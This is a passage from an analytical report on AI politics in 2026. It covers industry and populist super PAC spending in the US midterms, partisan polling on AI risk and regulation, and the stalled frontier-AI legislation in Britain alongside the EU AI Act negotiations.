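| Tomorrow Together (opposed) | None | Husted, Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan lost |

In these races, all five Democrats supported by the two big networks won, but only one of the eight Republicans they supported did. Party predicts the results much better than the candidates' views on AI or the source of the money. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat, Moskowitz, won with support from Leading the Future against the Republican, Singer, whom Public First supported.

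Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win the Republican primary in Alabama's 2nd District, and crypto groups also supported him. He lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though mapmakers had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.

Sources disagree on how many competitive races Leading the Future entered and lost. Gage counts three, while Hashim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), counts only South Carolina. They differ partly because of Buckhout's race in North Carolina. White reports that the network spent $509,000 on her primary, but the AI money in her general election came from Guardrails Alliance, which spent $612,000 against her.

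The Alliance for a Better Future, the family-policy coalition, spent about $2.1 million on its four losing Senate candidates. In its Kansas advertisement, it promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit." This gives some support to Gage's classification of the group with the tech right, even though its leaders call for tougher rules to protect children.

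### What would show that the money worked?

A group can easily achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake said its side won 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026. White calculated that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In Ohio, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

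The populists' perfect record has a similar problem. Gage reports 11 wins and no losses for them, because all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost. Both groups opposed Husted, so the record covers ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so many of the targets might have lost anyway.

If each of the ten had an even chance of losing, all ten would lose only about 1 time in 1,000, so a clean sweep would be impressive. But if each already had a 90 percent chance of losing because of the national mood, all ten would lose about 35 percent of the time without any advertisements. A clean sweep is even more likely when the results are correlated, as they are when voters turn against one party everywhere.

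Gomez, a California Democrat, is the most interesting case because a national swing to the Democrats doesn't explain his defeat. Still, incumbents can lose for many local reasons, and he is only one candidate.

A fairer test would compare how far the targeted Republicans' margins fell since the previous election with how far similar Republicans' margins fell where the groups didn't advertise. If, for example, the targeted Republicans' margins fell by nine points and the others' by eight, the advertisements might have accounted for about one point of the drop, enough to decide only a very close race. The comparison would be misleading if the groups had chosen opponents who were already more vulnerable.

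It would also be hard to find Republicans who hadn't faced this kind of attack. Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report that Merchant quotes in *A generative election* (2026). A comparison could therefore show that Guardrails Alliance's own advertisements added little, even if its message was helping Democrats generally. The cleanest method would be to show an advertisement in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those elsewhere, but few campaigns want to leave out voters they might need.

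Chow concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger over data centers helped fuel Democratic victories. Hashim thinks AI played a role but didn't decide how people voted, except in some local contests. Either view could be true even if the super PACs made little difference, since voters could be angry about a nearby data center without seeing an advertisement.

The two big networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital advertisements rarely discussed AI, according to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026). A victory for one of their candidates is therefore poor evidence that voters agreed with the network about AI. The donors may not mind, because an advertisement about Trump or China can elect a friendly legislator just as well as one about AI.

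This money is most likely to matter in primaries, where voters can't choose by party and many know little about the candidates. A few hundred thousand dollars may therefore introduce someone like Gober to much of a district. But the industry often lost in primaries too. AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in Illinois's March primaries, according to Fortune (2026).

### Do legislators fear it?

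A super PAC can influence Congress without winning many elections if legislators avoid a subject for fear of becoming its next target. White told NPR that Bores would have been one junior member with little effect on legislation, and that the groups were really "sending a message to other candidates" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). According to Kovacevich, Leading the Future was warning politicians not to push for AI rules without consulting the industry, while Public First was promising to support those who did.

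Deterrence is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to write. Researchers could compare how often legislators sponsored AI safety bills before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores as its target. If the threat worked, sponsorship by members facing difficult primaries should have fallen relative to sponsorship by members who were retiring or had no serious challenger.

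The visible evidence suggests that the threat was weak. Lasher campaigned on AI safety while watching what happened to Bores. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had opposed, criticized AI super PACs during his campaign and won his race for the state Senate. Illinois passed its law requiring audits, and members of Congress wrote stricter bills in the fall than in the summer. However, the politicians who spoke up may have been the ones hardest to frighten.

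The industry seems to have lost some confidence in its political spending. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico in June that the group was unlikely to attack anyone else as heavily as it had attacked Bores. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November.

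Democrats who want to override state AI laws may now have more to fear from opponents of that policy. Lori Trahan removed a provision overriding stronger state laws from her bill after Carson's group ran ads against her draft, though unions and leading House Democrats had also objected.

Leading the Future says that "2028 will show who actually cares." It finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, although each could again bring in more money for the candidate it attacks.

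## Do voters divide by party over AI?

Candidates preparing for 2028 have to think about their own party's voters as well as the super PACs. In 2026, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said AI was developing too fast and that the government had done too little to regulate it. But Democrats were more worried, and the gap between the parties seems to have grown during the fall.

Voters who fear AI may not want new rules for it, and those who want rules may not trust anyone in Washington to write them. Voters can also care about all of this but still choose candidates based on other issues, such as grocery prices. Poll results often differ considerably depending on whether the questions are about fear, regulation, trust or voting priorities.

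### How worried is each party?

From September 24 to 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too fast."

Four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had asked a similar question and found the parties much closer, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. The change of pollster could explain some of the difference, since YouGov's respondents volunteer for online surveys, while AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and interviews some people by telephone. The politics had also changed. In September, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and Trump called the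 danger a hoax ten days before AP-NORC began its interviews.

In YouGov's own September poll, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious." That answer measures strong concern, so it separates people who might all say in another poll that they were somewhat worried.

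The best evidence that the gap is new is a question YouGov has asked over several years. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives were about as worried as they had been in 2023, so Trump hadn't made them calmer, although he may have kept some of them from becoming more alarmed.

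Broader feelings about AI have changed less. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) were more concerned than excited about the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", compared with 50 percent a year earlier. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Our World in Data compared five surveys and reached the conclusion in its title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

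People also differ over which AI dangers worry them most. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults conducted from September 24 to 27, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Catastrophic-risk advocates can fairly say that most Americans share their concern, but not that most put loss of control first.

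### Rules and the race with China

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. That is too few opponents for Republicans to have been overwhelmingly against the idea. If Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample and all the opponents were Republicans, 70 percent of Republicans would not have opposed the standards.

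Polls that do give results by party show small gaps. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters polled in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans. The poll asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce too much agreement, and almost anyone who would not have to pay for an off switch would find the idea sensible. These problems probably inflate both parties' figures, so they cast more doubt on the level of support than on the small gap.

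A more general question produced similar results. In February and March, 65 percent of 1,330 adult citizens told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

Republicans dislike AI regulation less than they usually dislike regulation, and one poll compared the two attitudes directly. In November 2025, the progressive group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters which of two possible outcomes in AI regulation worried them more, then asked a similar question about government regulation of business in general. *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that the parties were at least 34 points apart on business in general but no more than 9 points apart on AI. Many Republicans evidently don't see AI rules as just another case of government interfering with business.

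The agreement weakens over China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that it was unclear how people ranked this against safety, since people can say yes to both when a pollster asks about them separately.

Polls that made voters choose between caution and speed on AI got very different results depending on the wording. In December 2025, Fox News offered voters a careful approach that would manage risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025). In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let China take the lead. Only 43 percent said limited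 regulation was the bigger risk, 33 percent said strict rules were, and the rest weren't sure. "Careful" is a more attractive word than "strict," and the second question made the possible downside of regulation much clearer.

In the March poll, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to worry about limited regulation, by 48 percent to 42. By September, Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries, according to a Politico poll summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Americans overall were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind, though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

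The AP-NORC poll also found that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats thought the government should give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A politician who wants a coalition across parties would therefore do better to talk about jobs and human control than about China or carbon emissions, which could divide voters by party.

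Slowing AI development also has more support than stopping it. Quinnipiac found that 47 percent wanted companies to slow development and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. This preference is closer to Dario Amodei's position than to Bernie Sanders's.

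The table shows the figures that can be compared by party. The *Trump and AI* online poll, conducted on September 15 and 16, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
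| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| The most powerful AI needs an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* (2026), September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

In September the parties differed widely on how serious the danger was but held similar views on putting safety first. A person can think a danger is unlikely and still want precautions against it.

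### Whom do voters trust?

Voters who want rules may still reject a particular bill because they don't trust the people who would enforce it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found a much larger Democratic lead among registered voters that same month, 42 percent to 29. The main reason is probably that the polls handled answers differently. AP-NORC counted people who trusted neither party, while Quinnipiac asked which party would do better and recorded "no difference" only if people volunteered it, as 13 percent did. Quinnipiac's question pushes doubtful people to say which way they lean, so it may be the better guide to an election, while AP-NORC's better measures whether anyone is enthusiastic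 about either party's plans.

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, also from September, likewise found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. This advantage was recent, or at least much clearer than before. In an NBC News poll from around the start of March, 33 percent of 1,000 registered voters called both parties inadequate on AI, and another 24 percent saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

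Trust in the federal government also depends on who runs it. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 36 percent of voters had a great deal of confidence or some confidence in federal oversight of AI, compared with 57 percent of MAGA supporters. Republicans have traditionally been more skeptical of federal regulation than Democrats, so these MAGA supporters may have been thinking of Trump's officials when they answered. If so, their confidence might fall under a Democratic president.

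Voters' distrust of the industry is stronger. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust makes it hard for Trump to persuade people that companies can police themselves.

### How much does AI affect votes?

In NBC's election-day survey, the voters who gave AI and data centers the most weight preferred Democrats by 30 points. Democrats led by only 12 points, 51 percent to 39, among all registered voters in Quinnipiac's late September poll, so voters who cared about AI were probably more Democratic than the electorate. But the issue may still have changed few votes, because some of these voters may have chosen a party first. A voter who already disliked Trump had a good reason to tell NBC that data centers mattered, especially after a year of Democratic advertisements about them.

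A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, has a stake in the result because it wants Democrats to keep talking about the subject.

AI was probably a secondary issue for most voters. In CBS News (2026) exit polls, economic issues hurt Trump's party, just as they had helped him win in 2024. Data centers are partly an economic issue because people blame them for higher electricity bills, so it may be impossible to separate AI completely from economic issues.

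Quinnipiac asked voters which party would handle each of seven issues better. Sixteen percent had no answer for AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent for health care, immigration and the other issues, which is another sign that opinions about AI aren't settled. Seventy-one percent said they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, but this was easy to say because the question didn't mention any downside or ask voters to weigh AI against other issues.

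Opposition to data centers is the least partisan of voters' views on AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed building one in their community, in line with the results of the local ballot measures. In the Quinnipiac poll, opposition had risen from 65 percent in March to 72 percent.

### What two earlier studies found

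Two academic projects began measuring party differences before most national politicians had taken a clear position on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republican officials and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials from both parties had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, such as more surveillance and misinformation, but they disagreed more about what to do. Democrats were more supportive of higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules, wage subsidies and a universal basic income. The parties already disagreed on these policies for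 reasons unrelated to AI.

By the fall of 2026, the pattern among voters looked almost like the reverse, with the parties far apart on how serious the risks are and close on basic safety rules. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because local officials follow politics much more closely than most voters do and Hatz and colleagues asked about a wider range of policies. Republicans and Democrats might well divide over a tax on AI companies today. Still, the officials' shared expectations in 2023 are weak evidence of what partisans think now, because the officials answered before Biden's order on AI, Trump's repeal of it, and the fights over state laws.

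In *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones describes the other project, which has surveyed 11 new people a day since April 2024. Respondents rate how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. The project had collected 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026.

Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 daily samples and 0.46 in the last 30. It rose slowly until about April 2025, then fell by nearly one point a year. Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024 and remained so.

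At the time, Trump had won the election but hadn't yet taken office, so people weren't reacting to his government's AI policy. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when they expect their own party to control the government. He also mentions that Elon Musk's association with AI may have put Democrats off, and that Republicans may have liked AI's growing commercial use. The data can't distinguish among these explanations.

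Eleven people a day take the survey, or about 330 a month, so a monthly average for one party might be based on little more than 100 answers. The long-term trend is much more reliable than any one month's average. The respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and aren't a perfectly representative sample.

Support for further AI development has declined since December 2024, and Republicans are now the more supportive party. Most Republicans also tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast, which is compatible with supporting further development at a slower pace. Voters also divide by gender and age. Men averaged 1.34 on support and women 0.67, and support fell faster among younger people than older ones.

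### Do voters follow their leaders?

Trump's "hoax" remark was a party cue, a signal from which supporters learn their side's position. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that once an issue is polarized, people tend to adopt their party's position and rely less on arguments about the issue.

An experiment is the best way to measure this. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran one on issues other than AI for *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several policies, so the researchers could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. On average, Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard was his.

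Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by telling half of a group of Republicans that Trump opposes mandatory testing, telling the other half nothing, and comparing the two halves' support for such testing. They would need a lot of people, because even with 500 Republicans in each half, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to six points. The experiment should also include a third group who hear that Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley want mandatory testing, because outside an experiment Republicans hear from all three men.

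Polls give weaker evidence because pollsters don't control what respondents have heard. *Trump and AI* is still useful because its interviews began the day after Trump's remark. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of his work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy. Most of the rest weren't sure (42 percent), and 18 percent disapproved.

Many Republicans also didn't know where Trump stood, so they couldn't follow his cue. When *Trump and AI* asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42 percent said innovation, 28 percent said safety, and the rest weren't sure.

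Democrats seem to have noticed more. Eighty-six percent disapproved of Trump's AI policy and only 10 percent were unsure. Part of this is surely automatic, because Democrats disapprove of nearly everything Trump does. But a leader can influence the other party's voters by giving them something to oppose. That would fit YouGov's finding that liberals account for the new gap in fear of extinction. Persuasion by Democratic leaders fits less well, because those leaders were divided until September and some were still courting AI companies.

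The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 66 percent in YouGov's poll to 54 percent in AP-NORC's, possibly because of Trump's cue. If so, the cue had a limited effect, because most Republicans still disagreed with him. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same question in the same way before and after such a remark.

### Will AI become a party issue?

*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, is the best-known account of how an issue comes to divide the parties. Its main example is race. In the 1950s both parties in Congress included supporters and opponents of civil rights. In 1964 the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act, while his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, voted against it in the Senate. Activists noticed the difference first, and ordinary voters gradually learned where each party stood.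 Some changed their opinions, others changed parties, and new voters chose a party with the difference in mind.

If AI follows this path, politicians will divide by party first and voters later, perhaps over many years. But some issues keep dividing both parties internally, as trade did for a long time. In 1993 the House approved the North American Free Trade Agreement with the votes of 132 Republicans and 102 Democrats, while most Democrats voted against it. Party leaders have reason to avoid votes on such issues, because every vote angers part of their coalition. Voters then hear contradictory positions from their own party and have no clear one to adopt.

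The table compares what each account predicts for AI with the evidence up to December 2026.

| | If leaders sort voters | If AI keeps splitting both parties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | More and more along party lines | Mixed or lopsided | The Senate rejected the state-law moratorium 99 to 1 |
| Worry about AI | The party gap grows | The gap stays small | The gap has grown |
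| Support for safety rules | The gap grows after leaders disagree | Both parties' voters want them | Both parties' voters want them |
| Trust on AI | People prefer their own party | Many trust neither party | 39 percent trust neither |

The second account fits better so far, except on worry about AI. Worry doesn't fit the first account either, because liberals and conservatives moved apart in their fears while Congress was still producing bipartisan majorities on AI. Under Carmines and Stimson's theory, Congress should have split first. Voters may have split earlier because they pay much more attention to the president than to Congress, and Trump's enthusiasm for AI was clear long before the Senate had anything to vote on.

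AI also raises several issues, and voters may divide by party over some sooner than others. In the terms of *How New Issues Become Polarized*, voters have started to disagree about the problem while still accepting some of the same policy tools. They are most likely to divide over tools that resemble ones the parties have fought over before. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,756 Americans about reasons for adjusting what AI systems produce. Respondents most strongly supported adjustments for accuracy and safety, and were more cautious about correcting bias or portraying society as it ought to be.

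The two researchers had expected Republicans to accept safety measures but resist corrections for bias, because Republican leaders had spent years attacking the moderation of social media. Ted Cruz used that argument when he called federal AI standards "woke." The argument is much harder to make against a bill to test whether models can help make biological weapons, unless the bill also includes rules about discrimination.

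The new Congress could change this quickly. If nearly all Democrats vote for an AI safety bill and Trump vetoes it, Republican voters will get a much clearer cue than they had in 2026. Progressives such as Adam Green would welcome the contrast between the parties. But it could turn away some of the Republican voters who now agree with them about testing, and progressives would need the votes of those voters' senators to override the veto.

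## How do parties and governments outside the United States divide over AI?

Democrats in Washington may have to wait for a new president before they can pass an AI safety law. A British prime minister with a solid majority faces far fewer obstacles. The House of Commons has no filibuster, nobody has a working veto, and the House of Lords can only delay most bills and by convention doesn't block those promised in the governing party's manifesto. In its manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful AI models. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons in July 2024, but by early December 2026 it hadn't introduced a bill to create them.

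In the European Union, some governments had a national AI company to protect. Australia's Labor Party removed the minister who most wanted strict rules, and China has no opposition party that could take up a dispute. Britain is therefore a good test of whether vetoes and filibusters explain why AI laws stall.

### Britain's missing bill

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, made AI safety a priority for Britain. In November 2023 he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm from AI. Sunak also turned a government task force into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. But he said Britain shouldn't rush to regulate, so the institute depended on companies' cooperation.

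Labour went further in its manifesto, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." In its first legislative program, the new government said only that it would look for appropriate legislation. In February 2025, after Trump returned to office, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a few months before the Trump administration renamed its own.

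British newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay aligned with the US government. Kyle later wanted a broader bill that would also settle how AI companies may use copyrighted work. That gave the bill more opponents, because musicians, authors and many members of the Lords were already fighting the government over copyright.

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, produced no bill either. She left the government in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Burnham also abolished the technology department, which Sunak had created three years earlier. Its AI Security Institute moved to a new department serving the prime minister, while the business department took over AI adoption and frontier technologies (James Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK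 Tech Governance*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend cabinet, but it wasn't clear how much of this work he would oversee day to day.

### Why Burnham's ministers won't legislate

In September, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). He said British copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there, and that the country lacks the necessary data centers and energy. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train.

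British copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images had to drop its claim that Stability AI infringed copyright by training a model, because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Most of the systems that worry Parliament come from California or China.

Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism." In his October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and recalled that Parliament's early child labor laws achieved little until 1833, when it created four factory inspectors to enforce them. The example supports his emphasis on expertise, but it also weakens his argument because the AI Security Institute,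 unlike the factory inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

Burnham sounded more alarmed when he spoke to a committee of senior MPs on November 30. He told them that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. He also quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then set out four principles, which Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) addressed the principle of human control to all nations.

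Burnham plans to pursue the principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Six days after Burnham spoke, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law more firmly. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the best models if it regulated them, and he opposed legally requiring independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

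That fear is reasonable, since the institute can't test a model that a company refuses to share. The EU, which has stricter rules, offers some evidence of how likely companies are to withhold models from Britain altogether. Meta and Apple have held back or delayed AI products in the EU, blaming European regulation, but the leading chatbots are still on sale there. Britain is a smaller market, so leaving it would cost companies less. Britain could also lose access without passing any law, as foreign customers did in June 2026 when the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models.

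The government may be acquiring some powers to test AI systems anyway. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is right, Reynolds was rejecting compulsory testing while his colleagues asked Parliament for the power to impose it. The two positions can be reconciled, because a discretionary power lets ministers leave companies alone until they see a reason to act, a choice that supporters of a testing law want to take away from them.

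### Labour MPs and the opposition

In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban building, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech for a new law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, and 15 former ministers. The government refused, and bills like Sobel's rarely pass without its help because ministers control most of Parliament's time.

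Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who published Burnham's remarks, wants something less drastic than a ban. He chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinizes Reynolds's department and has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. In November the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law and pointed out that no statute entitles the government to examine a model, learn about an incident or stop a release. It also recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the one Scott Wiener gave up in California.

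Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain even if it can't control what companies build elsewhere. Britain already does this with cars and medicines. But those terms wouldn't protect the country from an accident in a foreign laboratory, so Byrne's reply addresses Reynolds's point about jurisdiction better than his point about the risks.

On the day of Burnham's appearance, Kendall complained in *Prepare or decline* that AI had not yet been a top priority for the government (Kendall, 2026). She had been in charge of AI for ten months. British ministers must defend the government's policy in public or resign, so disagreements often become visible only after someone has left. This also helps explain the 15 former ministers on Sobel's side. They may have changed their minds, but it's equally possible that some held these views in office and couldn't say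 so.

The Conservatives are divided too. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned in July that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain overregulates (Koopman 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*), but Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, signed the letter for a ban. Burnham publicly credited Sunak with founding the institute. A Labour government that declines to legislate is closer to Badenoch than to many of its own MPs, so she has little reason to help Labour's rebels. With a large majority, such a government can ignore the rebels unless there are a great many of them.

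### France, Germany and Italy protect their companies

The EU has more points at which a law can be blocked than Britain does. The European Commission proposes legislation, which both the elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must approve. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and putting duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament added rules for the general-purpose models on which such uses can be built.

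In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy objected to these additions. In a joint paper, they argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Under the Council's rules, four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law. These three had nearly half, so they needed only one more country.

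France and Germany had their own AI companies to consider. Mistral, a Paris startup founded in 2023, hoped to compete with OpenAI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. The ministers who worked out the common position came from very different parties. Germany's Robert Habeck was a Green, France's Bruno Le Maire was a centrist, and Italy's Adolfo Urso belonged to the nationalist Brothers of Italy. Meanwhile, Greens in the European Parliament were fighting for binding rules on the same models. Politicians' positions on this issue depended less on their party than on whether they were responsible for a national economy.

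The three governments' argument had some merit, since a small European developer would find tests and paperwork harder to afford than Google would. Their opponents replied that if developers had no duties, the burden would fall on still smaller companies that built products on the models and couldn't inspect them.

Negotiators agreed on two levels of obligations in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models posing "systemic risk" would also have to test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. France kept asking for changes until February 2024, when all 27 governments accepted the text. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with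 Microsoft, which irritated lawmakers who had heard the company argue for European independence.

### How the Parliament voted

Parliament had adopted its own version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The sharpest dispute was over live facial recognition in public places. The European People's Party (EPP), the main center-right group, wanted to let police use it to find missing children or prevent terrorist attacks. The Socialists, the Greens and most liberals wanted a complete ban, and they won that vote. National governments later restored exceptions for the police.

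The final law passed in March 2024 by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The four large groups of the center and left (the EPP, Socialists, liberals and Greens) had about 490 seats, so at least 30 yes votes must have come from the nationalist right, the far left or members outside any group. The groups had already settled most of their disagreements in committee and in talks with governments, so the final vote is a poor measure of how divided they had been.

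The 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right. The EPP won 188 of 720 seats and three groups further to the right won 187, giving them a combined majority of 375. The EPP could now threaten to pass laws without the center-left. In November 2025, it relied on far-right votes instead to weaken environmental reporting rules for companies.

### The coalition for delay

Six days after that vote, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included a delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had called for a delay the day before. Sweden's prime minister had wanted one since June, and in July executives from dozens of companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration also complained regularly about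 European technology rules, but the AI Act's European critics had enough reasons of their own to object.

Supporters of the AI Act had a practical reason to accept the delay. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards were far behind schedule, so enforcing the duties on time would have meant judging companies by standards that didn't exist yet. Digital-rights groups worried that one delay would lead to others, and that companies would use the time to lobby for weaker duties.

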